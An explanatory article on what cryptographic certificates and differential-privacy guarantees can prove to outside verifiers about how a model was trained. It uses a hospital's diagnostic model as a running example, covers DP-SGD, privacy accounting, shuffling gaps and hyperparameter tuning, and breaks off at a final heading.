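# What Formal Guarantees About a Model's Training Can Certify to Outside Verifiers

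## What is a certificate about training, and what must be true for it to mean anything?

A certificate about training is evidence about how a developer trained a machine-learning model. Unlike an ordinary report, it comes in a form that an outsider can check by a fixed procedure. The prover, usually the developer, makes a claim about the training. The verifier, who decides whether to believe it, may be a regulator, a customer or a person whose data may have been used in training. The better kinds of certificate come with a stated limit on how likely a false claim is to pass the check.

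Suppose a hospital group trains a diagnostic model on 100,000 patient records and tells a regulator that the model is differentially private with ε = 2. Differential privacy bounds how much adding or removing one unit of data, such as a patient's record, can change the probability of any training result. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a tighter bound. Neither the regulator nor the patients watched the training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which people provide data, a company trains the model and a government audits it. The regulator wants convincing evidence that private training ran with the claimed settings. The data providers rely on the regulator, so its mistakes could affect every patient in the dataset.

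### What goes into a training run

Training turns data, code, settings and random numbers into weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. It starts from initial weights, which are often random, and each step changes them to make the model fit a batch of data better. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write a step as f(θᵢ, sᵢ, dᵢ) = (θᵢ₊₁, sᵢ₊₁), where θ is the weights, d is the batch, and s is whatever the update rule remembers from earlier steps. Chaining the steps gives the shorter form in *Holding Secrets Accountable* (2024), M ← T(D, J), where T is the learning algorithm with its settings, D is the dataset, J is the randomness and M is the finished model. J typically includes the initial weights and the order of the data and, in private training, the noise that the algorithm deliberately adds.

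Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, list what a developer would have to record to specify a training run in practice: dataset versions and the sampling policy, scripts and configuration, library versions, the learning-rate schedule, batch size and random seeds, the type of chip and its drivers, and the logs and output files. Chips and drivers matter because small differences in how they round and add numbers can grow over a long run. Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, point out that repeated runs can produce different weights even with identical code and data. So a developer who publishes everything still has not proved that the recorded run produced the weights in question.

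Most verifiers have far less than full access. Liu and Sharma distinguish three degrees of openness. Open training gives the outsider the data, the procedure and the settings as well as the model. Open weights gives the outsider the model, its architecture and the evaluation data, but no training data and no account of the procedure. API access only lets the outsider send queries and receive answers. A regulator might obtain the hospital group's weights on request, but they are a very long list of numbers with no readable trace of where they came from.

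*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Policharla, 2024) gives two reasons not to rely on an auditor with full access. Companies do not want to open their data and models even to an auditor, and auditors have typically been for-profit firms paid by the companies they audit. The hospital group has a further reason, since it wants to show that it protects its patients' privacy, and giving 100,000 medical files to strangers would undermine that.

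### Four kinds of claim

People use phrases like "verified training" for statements of quite different kinds, and evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The hospital group's ε = 2 is an indistinguishability claim. It means that removing any one record would change the probability of getting these weights by at most a factor of e², or about 7.4. This claim is about the procedure T and all the models it could have produced. A private procedure and a non-private one could produce the same weights, so inspecting the finished weights cannot verify the claim. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) argues that even an auditor who can send the trainer various datasets and inspect the resulting models cannot verify a differential privacy guarantee, so a verifier has to check the training itself.

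An execution claim says that a specific procedure, run on specific data, produced specific weights. The hospital group might claim that it trained the released model on a given dataset using DP-SGD, the standard private training algorithm, with a given amount of noise. Provers usually use execution claims to establish indistinguishability. Mathematicians prove once that the algorithm with those settings has ε = 2, and the prover then shows that the algorithm ran. But the theorem assumes that the noise was random, while the equation M = T(D, J) can hold for any J, including one that somebody picked. The prover therefore needs to provide evidence of where the randomness came from, as well as evidence for the equation.

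A patient who withdrew consent wants a narrower assurance, that the run did not use her record. Such data-use claims can be positive (the run used a record) or negative (it did not). According to Liu and Sharma, checking whether a sample went into training guards against a developer who trains on undeclared data, such as the questions of the test that will grade the model. Checking that a sample stayed out guards against a developer who falsely claims to have withheld it. The negative claim requires more evidence, because one step of the run is enough to show that a record was used, while showing that it was not used takes a complete account of every step. Differential privacy does not give the patient this assurance, since a model can satisfy ε = 2 with her record in the dataset.

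Last, an outcome claim is that particular weights reach a particular score on the verifier's data, for example that the model finds at least 90 percent of the tumours in a set of scans chosen by the regulator. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) contains an exact version. Its public statement consists of the model's architecture, the objective, the evaluation data, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and the claimed score. If the proof is sound, the developer cannot swap in other weights, change the architecture or the objective, or claim a score that the weights do not attain. Although the paper has "Proof of Training" in its title, the statement does not include the training data, so a model trained on stolen records could satisfy it.

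### Hashes, commitments and a proof with locked boxes

The simplest tool for tying a claim to a file is a hash, a short string computed from a file of any size. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. *AIBoMGen* (2026) checks a verifier's copy of a dataset or model by recomputing its hash and comparing it with the one on record. A match means that the copy is identical to the recorded file.

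A bare hash is useful only to someone who holds the file, and it can also leak information about the file's content. If the hospital group published the hash of each patient's record, anyone who could narrow a record down to a few thousand possibilities could hash them all and look for the match. A commitment prevents this, in the simplest construction by mixing a long random string into the file before hashing. It is hiding, meaning the published value reveals nothing about the content, and binding, meaning the prover cannot later open it to different content.

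With commitments, a prover can convince a verifier that hidden data has some property while revealing nothing else about it. The classic illustration comes from *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991). *Zero Knowledge Proofs* (2014), an introduction for general readers, retells it with radio towers. A map shows the towers, with a line between any two that are close enough to interfere. A plan assigns each tower one of three frequencies, and it is valid if no line joins two towers on the same frequency. On a large map, a valid plan can be extremely hard to find. The prover has one and wants to be paid before handing it over.

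The two parties play many rounds. In each round, the prover shuffles the names of the three frequencies at random, locks each tower's frequency in its own new box and gives all the boxes to the verifier. The verifier picks one line on the map at random. The prover hands over the keys to the boxes for the two towers at its ends, and the verifier opens them and checks that the frequencies differ.

If the plan is valid, the prover passes every round. This is completeness, which means that the verifier accepts a true claim when it is honestly proved. If no valid plan exists, at least one line joins two equal frequencies however the prover fills the boxes, so on a map with m lines the verifier picks a bad line with probability at least 1/m in each round. On a map with 1,000 lines, a cheating prover can survive one round with a probability of up to 99.9 percent, two rounds with up to about 99.8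 percent, and 10,000 rounds with up to about one in 22,000. Goldreich and colleagues prescribe m² rounds, a million on this map, which reduces the probability to at most e⁻ᵐ, here a number with more than 400 zeros after the decimal point. This is soundness, which means that a false claim passes only with a small, stated probability that the verifier can reduce by doing more work.

The labels taught the verifier nothing about the plan, because in each round it saw two different labels in random order, which it could have made up by itself. The shuffling keeps it from piecing rounds together. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) used this idea to define zero-knowledge proofs in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier, given only that the statement is true, could have produced on its own everything it sees in the exchange, or something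 practically indistinguishable from it. The definition also covers a verifier that breaks the rules to try to trick the prover into revealing more.

In the digital version, commitments replace the boxes. They must be binding, so that the prover can't change a frequency after learning which line the verifier picked, and hiding, so that the verifier can't read the plan. The verifier's picks must also be unpredictable. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that the verifier need not trust the prover's machine or even know its program, as long as it can trust its own coin tosses.

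The same 1991 paper extends the radio tower proof to any statement that a person could check efficiently if they had the secret evidence. Every such statement translates into a map of this kind, so it has a zero-knowledge proof if secure encryption exists. "I hold a dataset that matches this commitment, and training on it gives the weights in that commitment" is such a statement, because anyone with the data and the random numbers could check it by rerunning the training. *ZKBoost* (2026) spells out the three properties for training. First, an honest prover can produce a valid proof. Second, a prover whose proof passes must know a dataset from which the stated algorithm produces the model. Third, the proof reveals nothing beyond the commitments. The second property requires the prover to know the dataset because the mere existence of a suitable one, among all possible datasets, would be evidence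 of very little.

Hardware can also provide the same kind of assurance. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that isolates code and can sign a statement of which code it ran.

### Five questions for the verifier

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) reduces what such tools certify about a computation to an equation, Output = Program(Input). A regulator can accept the equation and still be badly misled about the hospital's model, because the equation doesn't establish whether this was the right program, where the input came from or what happened to the output afterwards.

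1. What exactly is claimed? "Differentially private" may refer to adding or removing one scan, one hospital visit or one patient. A patient with forty scans in the dataset gets much less from a promise about single scans. The regulator also needs to know which of the four kinds of claim the evidence supports, since a proof of accuracy on test scans does nothing for privacy.

2. With which parameters? The hospital group gave ε and left out δ (delta), a small additive allowance that usually accompanies it. Behind ε stand the settings of the training algorithm. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* names three that a regulator would want confirmed: the sampling rate, the limit on each example's influence and the amount of noise. The certificate has a parameter of its own as well, the probability that a false claim passes.

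3. Did the developer really run the procedure? A correct theorem about DP-SGD protects nobody if the group ran something else, by design or through a bug. Aguirre and Millet complained in 2024 that laws such as the EU AI Act demand detailed documentation of training and then take the provider's word for it.

4. Were the inputs authentic? A commitment to 100,000 invented records binds just as firmly as a commitment to real ones. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) is frank about this. Its certificates hold relative to a committed dataset, a provider who can freely choose or forge that dataset falls outside the guarantee, and the paper describes the assumption as consistent with earlier work on proofs of training. Evidence of origin helps, up to a point. Allen and colleagues give the example of a weather report: a program can show that the report came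 from a particular website, but not that it rained. In the same way, a signature from the hospital's record system would show where a diagnosis came from and leave open whether the doctor got it right.

5. Is the released model the certified one? Aguirre and Millet describe an auditor who correctly certifies one model while the provider puts another into service, with users unable to tell. An honest group can end up in the same position by updating its model with new patients' records after the audit. Tan and colleagues propose to bind the claims to the exact bytes of the model file, so that whoever downloads it can confirm that the claims belong to it. A doctor who sends scans to the hospital group's server has no file to check. For that case Policharla and coauthors treat it as a separate thing to prove that the certified model answered every query.

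## What does differential privacy promise about a trained model?

The hospital group's claim of ε = 2 rests on a definition that Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith published in 2006. Earlier methods, which mostly deleted or blurred parts of the data, often failed. In the mid-1990s, the Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees released their medical data without names, addresses or social security numbers. Latanya Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter roll for $20 and matched the two files by sex, date of birth and zip code. Only one record matched the governor, and she sent it to his office. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2025), in *Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, blame the lack of a formal guarantee, since nobody had stated precisely which attacks the release should withstand.

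### The definition

A training procedure T is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible results. Two datasets are neighbours if adding or removing one record turns one into the other. If each patient has one record, D could be the hospital group's 100,000 records and D′ the 99,999 that remain without a certain patient's. The set S could contain all the weights with which the model finds a tumour in a particular scan. Because the inequality must hold for every S, it covers whatever feature of the weights an attacker might look for. It must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so a record can neither raise nor lower any probability by much.

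If ε and δ were both zero, the two probabilities would be equal, so the trained model could not depend on the data. At ε = 2, with a negligible δ, a result that has a 1 percent chance without the record can have at most a 7.4 percent chance with it.

The δ term allows for rare results that break this ratio, and even a small δ can permit serious harm. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, point out that publishing one record picked at random from n satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n. The hospital group could therefore publish a randomly chosen patient's entire file and truthfully state δ = 0.00001. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, distinguish such "catastrophic" failures from "graceful" ones, in which a somewhat larger ε still holds. With the noise used in standard private training, only graceful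 failures occur.

### Why the weights alone cannot show it

The definition covers everything that T might have produced, so a verifier cannot confirm it from the finished weights. Randomized response, a survey method from 1965 that Fioretto and colleagues use as their first example, has the same limitation. The respondent to a sensitive question flips a coin in private. On tails, she answers truthfully. On heads, she flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with the sensitive trait answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone without it with probability 1/4. Either answer is three times as likely from one group as from the other, so the method has ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. But a "yes" on the survey form looks the same if the respondent skipped the coin flips and told the truth, in which case she had no protection.

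Differential privacy requires randomness in training. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a company that announces an average salary of $500,000 for its 25 employees and then, after hiring Rick, $505,000 for 26. Anyone can work out that Rick earns $630,000. Training without randomness has a similar weakness. Each possible result has a probability of either 0 or 1, so if a single record changes the weights at all, some result is certain with the record and impossible without it, which no finite ε allows.

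### What an outsider can infer

Suppose an insurer has a model's weights and wants to know whether a certain patient's record was in the training data. If all the records come from cancer patients, learning that hers was included reveals her diagnosis. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes a similar real case. Genetic studies had published only summary statistics about patients with a disease, but someone who had a person's DNA could in theory use the statistics to tell whether that person was among the patients. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust ended public access to the statistics.

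Any method that the insurer uses comes down to a set S of weights for which it concludes "used". The true positive rate is the probability of this conclusion when the group did use the record, which is Pr[T(D) ∈ S]. The false positive rate is the probability of the same conclusion when the group did not, Pr[T(D′) ∈ S]. Substituting these names into the definition gives

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

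*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives the limit in essentially this way. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) also proves the converse, that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if every possible guesser obeys this limit and its mirror image for "not used" on all neighbouring datasets. The limits on guessing are therefore equivalent to the definition.

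The insurer may care more about how confident it can become that the record was used. Its odds are the probability that the record was used divided by the probability that it was not. By Bayes' rule, seeing the weights multiplies these odds by the likelihood of those weights with the record divided by their likelihood without it. When δ = 0, this ratio is at most e^ε. An insurer that starts with even odds, which equal 1, therefore ends with odds of at most e^ε, or a confidence of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

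| ε | e^ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1% | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% | 99.97% |

For the hospital's patients, then, ε = 2 is a real but loose limit. An insurer that initially thought a patient was as likely as not to have taken part could become as much as 88 percent sure that she did, or that she didn't. At ε = 8, the definition alone rules out very little.

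These are upper limits for the best-informed attacker. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, assume an attacker who knows the training procedure, has the weights and may even control all the other records. Fioretto and colleagues also assume the attacker has unlimited computing power. A real insurer would usually learn less, though the guarantee doesn't specify how much less. A privacy audit, which tries such guesses on actual models, can show only that ε is at least some value.

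The same inequality gives much stronger protection against an outcome that is nearly impossible without the record. Suppose that training without a patient's record has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a model that outputs her file word for word. With her record, the chance is at most 7.4 in a billion, plus δ.

A single (ε, δ) pair summarises all this only roughly. Sarwate and colleagues note that any procedure satisfies a range of such pairs, with a smaller ε requiring a larger δ. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) instead describes a procedure by the full curve of error rates that the best guesser can achieve. The hospital group's "ε = 2" comes with no δ, so it does not specify even one complete pair.

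### How DP-SGD works

Abadi and colleagues' algorithm, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits each record's influence at every training step. They rejected training normally and adding noise to the finished weights because nobody has a useful bound on how far one record can move a neural network's weights over a whole run, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

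1. Sample a batch. Each record enters the batch independently with probability q. With q = 0.01, batches from the hospital's data average 1,000 records, and a given patient's record sits out 99 steps in 100. An outsider does not know which steps used it, and this uncertainty cuts the privacy cost of a step roughly in proportion to q.

2. Compute a gradient for each example. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which to change the weights to reduce the error on that example. Ordinary training needs only the batch's average. DP-SGD needs the gradients separately so that it can limit each one, and according to *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, this takes considerably more computation and memory.

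3. Clip. The algorithm shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C and leaves the others alone. If C = 1, a gradient of length 5 keeps its direction but shrinks to length 1, while one of length 0.3 stays as it is. Adding or removing one record can now change the sum of the batch's gradients by at most C. Without clipping there would be no such bound, and no amount of noise would be provably enough.

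4. Add noise. The algorithm adds a random number to each entry of the sum, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σC. The possible noisy sums with and without the patient's record now form two bell-shaped clouds whose centres lie at most C apart. If σ is large, the clouds overlap so much that a noisy sum says little about which one it came from. Doubling C doubles the noise as well, so the privacy calculation depends on σ and not on C.

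5. Update the weights. The algorithm divides the noisy sum by the intended batch size, multiplies it by the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. This step uses no patient data beyond the noisy sum, so it adds nothing to the privacy cost.

Clipping and adding noise both impair learning. Abadi and colleagues explain that if the clipping threshold C is too small, the average clipped gradient may point in a very different direction from the true gradient, while a larger C requires more noise.

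### Composition over thousands of steps

Each training step reveals a little about the records in its batch, and a run may have tens of thousands of steps. Composition theorems bound the total. Under the simplest one, k steps that each satisfy (ε, δ) together satisfy (kε, kδ). When δ = 0, this is because each step can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, so k steps can change it by a factor of at most e^(kε). The bound holds even though each step depends on the results of earlier ones. But 10,000 steps at ε = 0.01 would add up to ε = 100, which is too weak a bound to guarantee meaningful protection.

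That sum assumes that every step turns out as badly as it possibly can. In fact the privacy loss of a step, meaning the logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds, varies with the noise. Some steps point towards "used" and others towards "not used", and over a long run they partly cancel. Kairouz and colleagues quote a bound from 2010 that exploits this. If each step satisfies ε, then k steps together satisfy

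kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ̃))

where δ̃ is a small extra allowance that joins the overall δ. For the same 10,000 steps and δ̃ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives about 5.8 instead of 100. Kairouz and colleagues go on to find the exact limit for someone who knows only each step's ε and δ.

The trainer knows more than that, including the shape of the noise and the sampling rate. The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues uses this information to calculate certain averages of the privacy loss for one step, then adds them up over the run and converts the total into ε and δ. With q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε = 1.26 after 10,000 steps, while the older composition theorem gives 9.34. After 40,000 steps the figures are 2.55 and 24.22. The algorithm and its noise are the same in both calculations, and ε is smaller only because the proof is better. A stated ε is therefore an upper bound that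 depends partly on the quality of the proof. Sarwate and colleagues describe newer accountants that compute the distribution of the total loss numerically.

With these settings, the hospital group could stop somewhere between 10,000 and 40,000 steps and claim ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻⁵. A regulator who knows q, σ, δ and the number of steps can repeat the calculation in moments without seeing any records. But the calculation assumes the group clipped and added noise as declared. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* points out that the noise makes the model worse, so a trainer has a reason to use less of it.

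Privacy loss also accumulates across training runs. If the group retrains from scratch every year on the same patients, each time with ε = 2, simple addition gives a total ε of 10 after five years.

### Later processing

Nothing anyone does with the weights alone can weaken the guarantee, whether they compress the model, send it a million queries or compare its answers with a voter roll. Each possible outcome of such processing corresponds to the set of weights that would lead to it, and the definition already covers every set of weights. Kairouz and colleagues prove that the guarantee also holds when the processing is random. Sweeney's method would therefore gain nothing against a differentially private release beyond what ε and δ allow.

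Ponomareva and colleagues note that the usual proof for DP-SGD treats the whole sequence of noisy gradients as the output, although the trainer normally releases only the final weights. The trainer could therefore publish every intermediate version of the model and still keep to the same ε.

All this holds as long as later processing does not use the private records again. If the group fine-tunes the model on the same 100,000 patients' records without clipping and noise, the original guarantee does not cover the new weights.

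### What the guarantee leaves open

Differential privacy does not keep facts about the population secret. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study which finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer that knows a man smokes may then raise his premiums. But the study would have reached the same conclusion without him, so by this definition it did not violate his privacy. Similarly, an insurer that obtains a patient's scan could run it through the hospital's model and learn that she probably has a tumour, whether or not the group trained on her record. Near and Darais (2023) write in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that differential privacy "does not prevent somebody from making inferences about you."

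The definition also does not require the model to be accurate, so a regulator has to measure accuracy separately. A procedure that ignores the records and outputs random weights has ε = 0. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues reached 95 percent accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 2, compared with 98.3 percent without privacy. On small colour photographs they reached 67 percent at ε = 2 and 73 percent at ε = 8, compared with about 80 percent for a similar network without privacy. Those networks were small by today's standards, and Ponomareva and colleagues argue that with enough data and computation a private model can be nearly as accurate as an ordinary one.

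The loss of accuracy may also be greater for some groups than for others. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* warns that DP-SGD can amplify existing biases, and the NIST draft has a similar warning about private techniques in general. This is partly due to the definition, since a model that barely depends on any one record cannot learn much about a disease that only one patient has. When NIST announced the final guidelines in March 2025, its scientist Gary Howarth observed that small groups tend to stand out in data and may need more noise to protect them. But more noise makes it harder for the model to learn about those groups.

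Differential privacy also doesn't guarantee that the model behaves safely. If the model misses tumours because of a flaw in its design, or because thousands of records contain the same labelling mistake, removing one patient's record would make almost no difference, so training can satisfy the definition and still produce a dangerous model.

Finally, ε does not show how the group obtained the records. Ponomareva and colleagues stress that differential privacy addresses only anonymisation, not consent, transparency or limits on access to raw data. A group that took all 100,000 records without permission could train on them with ε = 2 and describe the training truthfully. The guarantee also covers only what the group releases, so it does not protect against an intruder who copies the original files from the hospital's servers.

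## How much do the parameters and assumptions change the promise?

The hospital group's ε = 2 may protect a patient fairly well or hardly at all, depending on what counts as one unit of data, how the group calculated ε, how its code picked the batches, and what else the group did with the records before the final training run.

### Records and patients

Suppose that ε = 2 holds for each record, and that the 100,000 records come from 10,000 patients with ten scans each. A patient who wants to know what the model reveals about her has to compare training on all ten of her records with training on none of them. She can work this out by removing the records one at a time. Let P₀ be the probability of some result with all ten records, P₁ the probability after removing one, and so on. The definition gives P₀ ≤ e²P₁ + δ and P₁ ≤ e²P₂ + δ, and combining the two gives

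P₀ ≤ e⁴P₂ + (1 + e²)δ

After ten removals the factor has grown to e²⁰, about 485 million, so the guarantee per patient has ε = 20. The sum that multiplies δ has ten terms, running from 1 to e¹⁸, so it is at most 10·e¹⁸. If δ was 10⁻¹⁰ per record, this upper limit gives a δ of about 0.07 per patient, and adding the terms exactly gives 0.008. If δ was 10⁻⁵ per record, both calculations give a number far above 1. Since no probability exceeds 1, the inequality then holds whatever the probabilities are.

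This is the worst case. Ten scans of one patient may not all push the model in the same direction, but a regulator cannot rely on that. The group could instead keep only one record per patient, or treat all of a patient's records as a single unit and clip their combined gradient. It could also aim for ε = 0.2 per record, which gives ε = 2 per patient and a δ about 60 times the per-record value, but this would require much more noise.

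Text has no natural unit. Training code cuts it into sequences of a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and DP-SGD normally protects one sequence. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the meaning of the guarantee therefore depends on the sequence length. The same ε and δ give a weaker guarantee with 32 tokens per sequence than with 128.

Google's technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters and gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The training software packs short documents into one sequence and splits long ones across several. It also draws some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee counts repeated sequences as separate units. By the calculation above, the guarantee for a sequence that occurs seven times weakens to ε = 14 and a δ of about 0.0001. Someone who has written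 hundreds of web pages gets no meaningful guarantee for her writing as a whole.

Published ε values use such different units that a smaller ε can mean a weaker promise. The examples below come from Ponomareva and colleagues, except for VaultGemma.

| Release | ε | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook statistics on users' movements | 2 | One user's data for one day |
| VaultGemma | 2 | 1,024 tokens of text |
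| Microsoft's stated practice | 4 | One user's contributions over six months |
| Google's phone keyboard, Spanish word prediction | 8.9 | All the data on one device |
| US Census Bureau demonstration data | 12.2 | One person |

Adding up Facebook's daily epsilon of 2 per user over 30 days gives 60, so the keyboard's epsilon of 8.9 may well be the stronger promise. Apple's epsilons of 2 to 16 are also per user per day.

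Two claims can use the same unit but differ in how that unit may change. The hospital group's definition allows a record to be added or removed. Another common definition allows a record to be replaced, which amounts to a removal and an addition. According to Ponomareva and colleagues, a replacement guarantee is about twice as strong at the same ε, so the group's ε = 2 corresponds to roughly ε = 4 under the replacement definition.

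### One run with several values of ε

Abadi and colleagues showed that a better proof gives a smaller ε for the same run, and current accounting methods still differ. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) considers a run of 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Rényi accounting, a close relative of the moments accountant, gives ε < 3.43, while a method that tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss gives ε < 1.96. Both bounds are correct, so a developer could reduce its stated ε by more than 40 percent by changing only the accounting software.

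Both calculations assume Poisson sampling, in which DP-SGD picks each record for a batch independently. Most training code instead shuffles the records and cuts the list into batches of equal size, so each record appears exactly once per pass through the data. Shuffling is faster, because fetching random records from a huge file is slow and chips work best with batches of constant size. Abadi and colleagues shuffled in practice but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis", and many later papers did the same.

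For the same run with shuffling, Chua and colleagues prove that ε is greater than 10.99. Because this is a lower bound, no better accounting method can reduce ε to the claimed 1.96. Taking the batches in a fixed order, without shuffling, gives almost exactly the same ε, about 11.00. One weakness of shuffling is that the batches have a fixed size, so an observer can use the other records' contributions to infer which batch contains the patient's record. Independent sampling prevents this because the other records' places carry no information about hers.

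That proof covers a single pass through the data and a worst case that Chua and colleagues constructed. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) tested actual training by measuring how well an observer could tell whether a run had used a chosen record. For a small network trained to recognise clothing, with a claimed ε of 1.0 and batches of 100, they found that ε was at least 3.46. With batches of 1,000 they measured only 0.96, which is compatible with the claim. Across the study, the measured ε was up to four times the claimed value for ordinary shuffling and up to ten times for two cruder versions of it. Many of the gaps appeared only with small batches and well-informed observers. An ordinary insurer may not be that well informed, but differential privacy is supposed to hold against every observer.

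The mismatch persists in 2026 because many large implementations still shuffle for efficiency, as *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) notes. van Dijk and Ertan (2026), in *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation*, study a close substitute for shuffling that is easier to analyse, in which each record goes to one randomly chosen batch per pass. With M batches in a pass, no meaningful guarantee exists if σ is below 1/√(2 ln M). For the hospital group, with 100 batches of 1,000 records, this minimum is about 0.33. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) finds similar limits for shuffling and extends them to Poisson sampling, up to constant factors.

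With enough noise and data, van Dijk and Ertan also prove strong protection. In one pass with σ = 1, about 11.4 million records in 1.14 million batches are enough to keep an observer's true positive rate within one percentage point of the false positive rate. Their formula overestimates this gap, which their numerical checks put more than ten times lower.

Developers can disclose the mismatch or avoid it by sampling as the proof assumes. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend that anyone who shuffles but assumes Poisson sampling also state the ε that holds without any benefit from sampling. In Chua and colleagues' example, a developer would publish an ε of 11 alongside the 1.96. In late 2024, *Scalable DP-SGD* identified no DP-SGD run on a massive dataset that had used Poisson sampling. VaultGemma's developers later did so with a variant that pads batches that are too small and truncates those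 that are too large. Padding made up less than 2 percent of the total batch size, and they saw no significant slowdown.

### Choosing the best of many runs

Developers usually train a model many times with different hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or the clipping threshold, and keep the best result. The choice of settings can reveal something about the data. Papernot and Steinke (2021) show this in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* using a simple classifier and 40 artificial data points. When they added eight unusual points, a different setting gave the best accuracy, so anyone who learned the chosen setting could infer whether the unusual points were in the data. If the hospital group tunes its settings on the records without privacy and then does one private run, ε = 2 covers only the private run.

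Making every trial run private helps, but releasing the best model can still require a larger ε than a single run does. Suppose that a run produces a poor model with a probability of 1 percent if the data include a certain patient's record, and 7.4 percent if they do not. The ratio is about e², the most that ε = 2 allows. The best of ten models is poor only if all ten are poor, so the ratio between the two probabilities grows to 7.4¹⁰, or about e²⁰. Releasing the best of ten models can thus require ε = 20, the same as releasing all ten. Ten poor models in ten runs is so rare that even a small δ would cover it, but a guarantee with δ = 0 has to include it.

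Papernot and Steinke's remedy is to draw the number of runs at random, use a random setting in each, and release only the best model. If the released model is poor, the search most likely consisted of a single run, so the ratio stays much closer to that of one run. If each run satisfies ε with δ = 0, the whole search satisfies 2ε for a suitable distribution of the number of runs. *Private Selection from Private Candidates* (2018), which they build on, had reached 3ε with a different distribution. The hospital group's total would be ε = 4 with the newer distribution and ε = 6 with the older one.

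The 2018 paper describes private tuning as "essentially for free", but Papernot and Steinke warn that doubling or tripling ε could be prohibitive. Their method also has a practical drawback. Under the distributions that give these results, the most likely number of runs is one, in which case there is no search. *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) cites findings that, for a reasonable number of trials, adding up the privacy loss with a good accounting method often gives a smaller ε than the 2018 method. A general improvement looks unlikely, because *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) constructs a case in which the true privacy loss almost equals the general limit, although the loss may be lower for particular training algorithms.

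According to the same paper, developers often ignore the privacy loss from this search. As a compromise, Papernot and Steinke suggest reporting ε both for the final run alone and with the search included. For the hospital group, these figures could be ε = 2 and ε = 4. Ponomareva and colleagues write that using default settings adds no privacy loss, if good defaults exist.

### Public pretraining data

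The hospital group may have started with a model that somebody else had trained on public data and used DP-SGD only to adapt it to the patients' records. This is the most common way to apply differential privacy to very large models, and it works well. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a language model that lost about 3 percent of its performance when adapted this way with ε = 6.7. Two others trained privately from the start lost 14 percent at ε = 5.36 and 34 percent at ε = 6.06, though the tasks and units of privacy differed.

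Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini object to calling such models private. As the VaultGemma report presents their argument, the label applies only to the adaptation data, while the original training data remain at risk. For example, a patient may have described her illness in an online forum without expecting a model to repeat her words. If the model memorised her post during pretraining, later private training does not erase it, and people who trust the label may have a false sense of security.

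Ponomareva and colleagues accept that public datasets can contain private information, but they conclude that developers should select such data carefully rather than avoid it. VaultGemma's developers instead applied differential privacy to the pretraining itself, which made the model considerably less capable. It scored 11 percent on a trivia test, compared with 40 percent for a Gemma 3 model of the same size trained without differential privacy. Overall, the developers compare VaultGemma to ordinary models from about five years earlier. But even VaultGemma uses a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, that Google built without differential privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues list tokenizers among the parts that developers must adjust or account for to obtain a rigorous guarantee.

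The hospital group's ε = 2 still holds for its own patients. But the certificate has to specify which data it covers, because the guarantee does not protect the people whose data went into the original model.

### Does a large ε mean anything?

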